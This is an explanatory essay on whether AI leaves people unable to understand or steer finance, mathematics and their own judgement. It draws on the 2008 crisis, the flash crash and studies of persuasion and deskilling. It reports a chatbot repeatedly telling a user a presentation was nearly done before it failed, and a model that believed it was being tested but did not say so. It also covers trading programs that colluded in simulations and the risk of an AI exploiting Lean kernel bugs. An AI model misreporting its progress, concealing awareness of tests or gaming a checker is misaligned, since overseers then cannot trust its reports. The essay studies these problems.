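Understanding of the system could be partial, distributed or absent. It is partial if a few people understand the whole system and everyone else relies on them, as Harari's figure suggests. It is distributed if many people each understand only a part, as Brunnermeier thinks was the case before AI. It is absent if the system has some part that nobody understands at all.

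Understanding of finance looks mostly distributed among many people. A loan officer knows which borrowers are likely to repay, a lawyer knows who gets paid first in a bankruptcy, and a manager at a clearing house knows what to do if a bank misses a payment at noon. Harari himself said in an interview with Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that the most brilliant physicist in the world cannot build an atom bomb alone, because she needs miners, engineers and people to grow her food. His point was about cooperation, but it applies to knowledge too, since she probably does not know how to run a uranium mine.

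If so, there may already be no one who understands the whole of finance, and democracies have survived that. Harari's argument then depends on a narrower premise, that AI will create parts of finance that nobody understands or stop people from combining what they know. Two financial crises that predate the current wave of AI show how much damage each of these problems can do.

### What people knew about mortgages

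In the years before 2007, American banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors slices of the repayments. Investors in the safest slice lost money only after investors in the other slices had lost all of theirs. Suppose a pool contains three loans, each with a 1 in 10 chance of default, and the safest slice loses money only if all three default. The chance of that is 1 in 1,000 if the defaults are unrelated, but 1 in 10 if a fall in house prices would make all three borrowers default together.

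Rating agencies assumed that mortgage defaults would be only loosely related, partly because house prices had not fallen nationwide since the 1930s. According to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83 per cent of those.

Regulators misjudged the danger as well. In 2006 the IMF thought that spreading credit risk among many investors had made the financial system more resilient. In March 2007 Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that the trouble in subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained. That July he cited estimates of $50 billion to $100 billion in losses. By April 2009 the IMF expected write-downs of $2.7 trillion on American loans and securities of all kinds.

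Yet much of the missing knowledge existed, spread among different people. Some mortgage brokers knew they were recording invented incomes. An FBI official warned in 2004 that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic, and the investor Michael Burry read the documents for individual securities and began betting against them in 2005. But the people who had this knowledge were often not the ones making the decisions, and many of those in between earned fees on every loan that went through.

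There was also too much to read. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England calculated in 2009 that an investor in the most complicated securities would have had to read more than a billion pages to understand them. Lawyers had written those pages and could have explained any one of them. It was also crucial to know how many borrowers would default together if prices fell everywhere at once, but nobody had recent experience of that.

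### Fourteen seconds in May

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered too quickly for anyone to work out why. At 2.32 in the afternoon, a fund manager began using a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

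High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and sold them on, largely to one another. This raised the volume of trading, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The Dow Jones index, already down that day, fell about another 600 points in five minutes and regained most of that in the next twenty. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

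The exchange's software then paused trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Nobody had to know why the price had fallen for the software to pause trading. The designers of the pause only had to know that prices sometimes move out of control. People generally steer by feedback in this way.

Harari told Gardels that shutting a system down works only for small malfunctions, because nobody could shut down all the world's armies and health systems once AI was running them. The pause in trading during the flash crash fits his claim, since it covered only one kind of contract on one exchange. But he may underestimate how much people can shut down briefly. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for about a week, and most of them reopened.

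Regulators took almost five months to publish their account of the crash. Five years after the crash, prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty, though researchers still disagree about how much his orders contributed. Each program trading on the afternoon of the crash had an owner who could explain its purpose, but nobody could explain what the programs were doing together until investigators had pieced the records together.

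Understanding what happened was still useful, even though it came late. Regulators limited how far a single share's price can move within a few minutes, and required the exchanges to build one shared record of all orders so that the next investigation would be quicker. This partly answers Harari's worry about accountability. Voters can hold regulators and traders to account without understanding futures contracts, but they need someone who can find out what happened and is obliged to tell them.

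### Traders that nobody programmed

The fund's program followed a rule that fits in one sentence, but a program that learns to trade by trial and error may not have any such rule for investigators to find.

In a study published in 2025, the economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put several such programs in a simulated market, where each learned from its own profits and losses. The programs came to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which made all of them more money at other traders' expense. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate with one another.

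The programs reached this result in two ways, which the researchers called "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". The first occurred in some markets, where a program held back as long as prices suggested that the others were holding back too. When prices suggested otherwise, it traded aggressively for a while, which punished everyone. The second occurred in other markets, where a program would try an aggressive trade, lose money through bad luck and never try it again. Since the others learned in the same way, they all became too cautious.

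Competition law mostly looks for an agreement, and people who fix prices usually leave emails or phone calls behind. A regulator who searched the offices of firms using these programs would find no agreement and no such records, and the managers could honestly say they didn't know why profits were so good. Nobody at the firms would understand what was happening, but people could still find out. The three economists did so by running the market many times under different conditions, which a regulator cannot do with the real one.

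Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) tested trading programs based on language models, which people instruct in ordinary English. The programs followed their instructions consistently, even when doing so lost money. This makes each program easier to understand than one that learned to trade by trial and error. But Lopez-Lira warned that many programs using similar models might react to the same news in the same way, and the whole market could then move in a direction nobody had asked for.

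Both studies are simulations, so they show what could happen in real markets, not how often it does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial uses because they can't fully limit its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. This caution offers some protection, but only if firms maintain it while their competitors experiment. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, several of whom work at the Bank for International Settlements, point out that better information processing has already made finance more efficient and its risks more complex.

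### A proof that nobody had understood

Mathematics shows what people can do when nobody understands something but they can check it very well. The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns long lists of simple equations, each linking two unknown numbers. According to the conjecture, even when some choice of numbers satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding a choice that satisfies just 1 per cent can be as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method.

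In September 2026, rumours spread that OpenAI had a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, at first thought the news was a joke, and three computer scientists rushed to publish a result of their own. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October along with 371 other results. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently humans had understood almost none of them yet.

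He was nevertheless fairly sure that the conjecture was now a theorem, because OpenAI had also written the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. A fairly small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, without understanding what the proof is about. Sometimes this is the only practical way to check a proof. When Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, the Lean version ran to 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than 200 days.

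Lean's kernel has to be correct, however. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that past bugs in the kernel allowed proofs that 0 equals 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug to "prove" something false. But mathematicians had not yet needed to retract any AI result that came with a Lean certificate, though they had needed to retract several without one.

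Mathematicians argued over a similar question after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. According to Defector, an American website, some mathematicians celebrated, while others asked whether a proof that people could not verify was a proof at all. Appel and Haken at least understood the method, and left only the cases to the computer.

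### What understanding adds to a proof

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for about seventeen years. When she first read OpenAI's paper, she found it impossible to follow without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied when known results seemed to rule that out. She told Aaronson that the central construction was "some alien craziness".

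Within a few weeks, she and several colleagues, including Khot and Minzer, had a good idea of how the proof worked. According to Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, she then gave a three-hour public lecture on where earlier attempts had got stuck and how a new way of encoding information avoided the obstacle. She ran out of time before reaching one of the main technical parts. She also picked out a few tricks in the proof that might be useful elsewhere. Lean had confirmed every step by then, but its check could not show which steps were worth reusing.

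In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis similarly thinks the real innovation in one of his papers was its definitions, not its main theorem. Other people later built on those definitions in a 700-page book.

Understanding also helps people see what a theorem does not imply. In November a startup used AI to prove a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The result rules out one kind of advantage over ordinary computers, which most experts had not expected to exist. One professor told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead, and later partly withdrew the remark. The proof had a Lean certificate, but that did not help because the mistake was about what the theorem implies.

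Mathematicians have mixed feelings about what they have gained from AI. Aaronson was pleased that his conjecture was true but disappointed that people hadn't proved it first. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) describes similar feelings about AI solving a problem that Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a student. An anonymous early-career mathematician, in a collection of posts at Planet Musings (2026), had solved enough open problems with AI in a month to publish ten papers that semester, but thought it would clearly be wrong to do so. The only reason this person could still imagine for valuing mathematicians was that they are humans who work to understand what AI produces.

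That could be a very large job. In the same collection, the physicist Matt Strassler complains that there are not enough experts in the world to verify OpenAI's papers and turn them into something shorter. If each of the 372 results needed five experts for a month, the release would take 155 years of expert work, and Strassler expects many more such releases. Mathematicians would probably understand the most important results and leave the rest, so the lack of understanding might be temporary for any proof that people care about but permanent for most others.

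### Why banks have no Lean

A bank's customers would welcome something like Lean, and parts of finance already have similar checks. Bookkeepers have used double entry to catch errors for more than five hundred years, and a clearing house confirms that every purchase has a matching sale. But a checker for a whole financial system would face difficulties that mathematicians don't have.

Mathematicians agreed on what the Unique Games Conjecture said long before anyone proved it, but people disagree about what a banking system should do. A system that lends freely to young families will need rescuing more often than one that lends only to the rich, and voters disagree about how much of that risk to accept.

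Even when people agree on the aim, a checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises. In 2006 it could have verified all the arithmetic behind a mortgage security, including the 1 in 1,000 chance in the example above, but not the assumption that defaults were unrelated. During the flash crash, the fund's selling program seems to have done what its instructions required. A perfect checker would have approved it, because the fault was in the instructions and in how other programs responded to the selling.

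People change their behaviour in response to a financial system. A theorem stays true however many people rely on it, but a mortgage security can become riskier when investors trust it, because their money lets lenders make worse loans.

When there is no one to check how banks work, people mostly judge them by their results, but those results can stay good for years while risks build up. No federally insured American bank failed in 2005 or 2006, and 140 failed in 2009. Someone who judged the banks by their recent record would have been most confident just before the crisis.

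### Whether AI could explain things instead

AI might also make systems easier to understand. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to state what one part of the proof had to achieve, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. In 2006, a system with the same ability that read a thousand pages a second could have finished Haldane's billion pages in under twelve days, then listed the pools with the most doubtful incomes. PYMNTS reported that Hyun Song Shin, head of research at the Bank for International Settlements, told the bank's annual meeting in 2024 that AI could help central banks monitor economic trends, though he thought it might also amplify swings in markets.

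This is a real objection to Harari, who mainly considers how AI could make finance harder to follow. It is strongest where thousands of people each understand part of a system, because AI can bring together what they already know. AI could also show bank customers some of the steps that computers now hide from them. Whether people would get such help depends partly on who controls the records. In 2006, many of the firms that held the loan files had little reason to want them examined closely.

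The explanations could also be wrong. Moshkovitz could judge Astra's answer because she had spent years on the problem, but a pension saver could not judge an explanation of her fund in the same way. If the system is itself an AI, people need a way to look inside it that does not rely on its own explanations.

Interpretability researchers are trying to find out how AI models work. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability team publishes, states of these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Engineers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces, so they lack the kind of understanding that people had of the reservation computers of the 1970s.

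The team's long-term aim was to explain a model's mechanisms completely by breaking the model into parts that people could interpret and working out how the parts interact. This has proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading their output. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. By contrast, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers keep finding simpler and more accurate accounts of small parts of models, and that full understanding is still worth pursuing because it makes it much easier to tell what is going on.

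A less ambitious method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. The model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. One copy learns to describe that list in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information.

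The researchers used this method to examine Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed their findings by other methods. This confirmation was necessary because training rewards the two copies for accurate reconstruction, not for descriptions that are true or easy to read. The copies could in principle do well with wording that does not mean what a human reader would take it to mean.

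Lindsey considers this kind of translation tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. They may be good enough to start an investigation. A regulator who suspected a bank's trading model of colluding could look for signs that it was predicting that its rivals would hold back, then check any it found against the record of trades. Finding no signs would not rule out collusion.

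## What has been observed in people who use AI?

Hundreds of millions of people talk to an AI model every week, and many feel more capable as a result. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used a chatbot every day. Between April and July 2025, the participants recorded short videos about three of their experiences with AI, then talked to researchers for about two hours at home or at work. Twelve also gave a joint interview with a friend or relative, so the researchers could compare the two accounts.

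Participants described gains in five dimensions of agency:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Getting tasks done | A man fixing a door photographed a part he could not name, and ChatGPT recognised it |
| Cognitive | Thinking clearly and forming opinions | A man in Berlin organised his thoughts about philosophy |
| Affective | Understanding and managing emotions | A woman calmed down enough to trust her own judgement |
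| Relational | Dealing with other people | A salesman used personality profiles to prepare for an interview |
| Structural | Finding a way through institutions, or changing them | A parent learned enough about autism to question a son's clinicians |

People reported structural gains less often than other kinds, and those gains mostly helped them get through a system, not change it. The parent gained some local understanding and a better chance of correcting a mistake, but no say in what support the state provides. Many participants felt more capable in their own lives but unable to affect what AI would do to society. A German actor said "I can't stop it" about that future.

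Some people still felt more capable after AI had seriously failed them. An American business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it told her several times that the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she thought it had done her far more good than harm, including helping her leave a religious cult.

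People with unpredictable lives and little support tended to use AI for more things and to report the largest gains. One woman, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends, called her chatbot a "big sister". A teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends used his mainly for paperwork and lesson plans. This is a little worrying because the people who relied on AI for the most things were often those with the fewest friends or relatives to tell them when it was wrong.

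The study records how people felt, and they may have been mistaken about what caused the changes they described. A woman in Singapore credited AI with speeding up her career and raising her pay, but she might have been promoted anyway. Beacock and colleagues deliberately recruited keen users, so they did not hear from people who had tried chatbots and given up. Google, which makes its own chatbot, paid for the research. The interviews also took place before AI agents were widespread.

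### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to tell. *Who's in Charge?* instead examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

They looked for three ways in which a conversation could distort a person's judgement. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. A chatbot might distort her beliefs about reality by leading her to think the forest is only scrubland. It might distort her value judgements by pressing her to rank jobs above wildlife when she does not really think that. Or it might distort her actions by writing a letter to the council that she sends even though it does not express her view. The first two distortions threaten what Raz called independence. The third can happen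 to someone who knows the facts and what she values but is in a hurry.

One Claude model discarded largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each distortion. For beliefs, it was mild if Claude failed to correct a wrong statistic, moderate if Claude endorsed a questionable belief, and severe if Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. The scale for values ranged from users occasionally asking for Claude's opinion to systematically leaving moral judgements to it, and the scale for actions ranged from seeking advice about minor decisions to handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

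Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

The rates were much higher in personal matters. Counting both moderate and severe cases, the researchers found some potential for distortion in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent of those about health. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. Claude was more likely to agree too readily with what the user already suspected, for example about what a partner was secretly thinking, than to invent a false story, which it rarely did.

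These ratings are rough. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that test is lenient on a four-level scale, because a model could rate every severe case as moderate and still pass.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. They gave a thumbs up less often than average when they had acted against their own values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it. User ratings are therefore a poor safeguard against false beliefs, since people who believe something false have no reason to complain about it.

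### Why the study measures potential

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values or what she does afterwards. Someone who asks Claude to write a message to her boyfriend may be delegating sensibly, or she may be losing the habit of saying what she means, and the transcript could look the same in either case. *Who's in Charge?* compares such conversations to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about her own illness. This control gives doctors the potential to disempower their patients, but good doctors do not do so.

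The researchers looked for signs of actual harm and found people who had apparently acted on a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and people who had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say, "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true figures are higher, because many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice will not return to say so.

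The study did not compare these people with people who had asked someone else. Friends also take sides in a quarrel after hearing only one account, and some write bad text messages. The study therefore cannot show whether Claude made these people's judgement worse than it would otherwise have been. It also cannot explain why the potential for distortion rose in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The models changed, but the users who left ratings may also have changed, and some may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

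### Winning an argument

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from the habits of the people who choose to use it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with nearly 7,000 people and 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again.

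The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did. AI outperformed professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

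AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Slowing it down also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

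In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), political scientist Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. By that standard, much of what AI did in these experiments was persuasion. But 37 claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, which leaves people little time to inspect each one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and that people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

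Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed AI models to argue with nearly 4,000 Americans for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. An instruction to use only accurate information made the models much worse at spreading false beliefs, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. These protections were effective but depend mostly on the company that runs the model, and users did not protect themselves very well.

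Most of the effect on opinion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they did not detect a lasting effect on donations. This suggests that a single conversation does little to change a person's long-term views, though it could matter a great deal on the day before an election.

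### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss whatever topic the researchers gave them, but outside a laboratory, a chatbot has to find an occasion to bring up politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this only when the topic fit naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. Other participants used the same chatbot without the covert persuasion, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the eight weeks.

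The open conversation changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert argument changed it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. A broader measure based on three questions detected a covert effect about a tenth the size of the open one.

The covert argument rarely came up. Basic income was mentioned in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, even though the researchers had picked a topic with many natural openings. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's pages, but 40 per cent of the group still never encountered the argument. Even for people who did encounter it, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity does not fully explain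 the weak result. A passing remark is probably also a weak way to change someone's mind.

However, the gap between 1 and 21 points may exaggerate the difference. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, and such effects can fade a great deal within months. But their study also made covert persuasion easier in some ways, since they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

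Although this attempt was restrained, people who received the covert arguments thought the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers if they could switch to another chatbot. A company could also try methods that the experiment did not, such as training a model to be persuasive or slanting its answers on many subjects at once. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion outside such studies and found none.

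### Whether supervising AI wears people out

People who use AI agents, unlike people who chat with AI, are supposed to supervise the agents' work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than its user can read, so she starts to approve its steps without reading them. Since the agent is usually right, she becomes less alert to mistakes. And since she no longer does the work herself, she gradually loses the skill to recognise mistakes even if she looks for them.

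The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". When machines take over routine work, people are left to handle emergencies without the practice that the routine work gave them. A nurse who has accepted 2,000 correct doses from a machine may accept the next one even if it is ten times too large, and she will have had little recent practice at working out doses.

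Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training on their approvals may produce agents whose plans are easy to read but hard to check. The researchers present this loop as a possibility and have not observed it.

Not every lost skill reduces a person's agency. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but still gets where she wants to go using satellite navigation. It is different when a nurse loses the ability to notice a fatal dose, because part of her job is to catch the machine's errors.

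### What people learn with AI, and what they lose

Programming provides some of the best evidence that AI can stop people acquiring the skills they need to supervise it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked developers to learn an unfamiliar library, some with AI and some without. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers (InfoQ, 2026). According to Anthropic, those with AI were not significantly faster and averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is much of what supervising a coding agent involves.

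*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found something similar with 55 students. Right after the session, 85 per cent of those who had worked alone could accurately recall a line of the code they had just handed in, compared with 48 per cent of those who had used AI. Two days later, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall any line. But on one of the tasks, the students without AI had worked almost twice as long, which may explain some of the difference.

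AI may also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people in which those given AI did better at tasks such as mathematics and reading while they had it. Once they had to work alone, they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to quit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

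In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, with or without AI. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed AI for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead and wrote better essays without help.

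One likely reason for the different results is study time. Both groups of undergraduates spent about the same amount of time, but those with AI spent more of it reading and less writing. At home, a student whose essay is finished after ten minutes may well stop there. The experiment shows that AI can help people learn more in a given amount of study time, but it doesn't show that they will study for as long when they are free to stop.

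What people ask AI to do probably matters too. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, most AI users asked it to explain things, and they kept their gains. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays at first, but had no advantage a week later. InfoQ reports the same pattern among Shen and Tamkin's developers. Those who asked about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, and those who had AI write the code scored below 40. But participants chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with. Some of the groups were also tiny. Only 9 per cent of AI users among the undergraduates mainly had it do the work, which is probably fewer than ten students.

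### Old skills and longer periods

Most of these trials tested whether people learned something new, usually over an hour or a few days. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues are also concerned with experts who might lose existing skills over months or years.

The most direct evidence about experts comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4 per cent three months afterwards. This looks like a loss of skill or attention in people with years of practice. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to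 use AI, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones.

Evidence from schools covers a longer period. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After they took up AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell. This study was not a randomised trial either, but even if the students who took up AI were weaker, that would not easily explain why their marks moved in opposite directions.

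Some experienced workers seem to learn from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant remained more productive than before, even when the system broke down. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting tool, though junior ones did not. These workers still handled customers or drafted patents themselves, with suggestions from a machine, so they got more practice than someone who only approves an agent's finished work.

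It is plausible that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them, but the trials support only part of this claim. People who handed over a task often learned less about it, but no trial followed people who supervised AI agents for months and measured whether they became worse at it.

An employer could find out fairly cheaply by planting known errors in an agent's work and checking whether its supervisor notices them, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. If people caught 80 per cent of planted errors in January and 50 per cent in June, their employer would know that something was wrong and could give them breaks or regular work without AI. The researchers acknowledge that this is a form of surveillance and that managers might use the results against staff.

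Detecting a loss of skill requires testing people without AI, because their ordinary output hides it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people can produce the same work with AI even though one is learning and the other is losing the skill. The difference shows in contests that ban AI, but hospitals and banks seldom run comparable tests.

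### From one user to everyone

These experiments compare people who have AI with similar people who do not. The comparison can show fairly well whether AI changes an individual's opinions or skills, but it misses changes that affect both groups.

Suppose 100 nurses apply for ten jobs, and a researcher gives ten of them a chatbot that improves their applications. If six of the ten get jobs, the chatbot has clearly helped them. But if all 100 had used it, the average nurse's chance would still be one in ten, because there are only ten jobs. If the hospital then automated half the work and hired only five nurses, every applicant's prospects would fall, with or without a chatbot. A trial comparing nurses with and without the chatbot could miss that fall. The loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues fear is this kind of change.

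An effect too small to matter to one person can also decide something for everyone. If a chatbot that all voters used moved 1 per cent of them from no to yes, a proposal that would have lost by 49.6 per cent to 50.4 would win by 50.6 to 49.4. The few voters who changed their minds might think they had good reasons. But a rival chatbot might move just as many voters the other way. Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could strengthen whoever owns the best models, or could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. Their experiments cannot show which is more likely, because that depends on who gets to use the models and which causes the companies allow the models to argue for.

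To measure collective influence, researchers would have to follow groups and institutions instead of single users. They could check whether strikes still win concessions in industries that have automated, or whether councils that receive thousands of AI-written objections become more or less responsive to residents. Such studies would take years, and researchers would struggle to find a town without AI for comparison. People's own accounts of their influence are a poor substitute. The German actor who felt powerless about AI may have been right, but in the OECD's 2023 survey most people already felt they had little say in what their government did.
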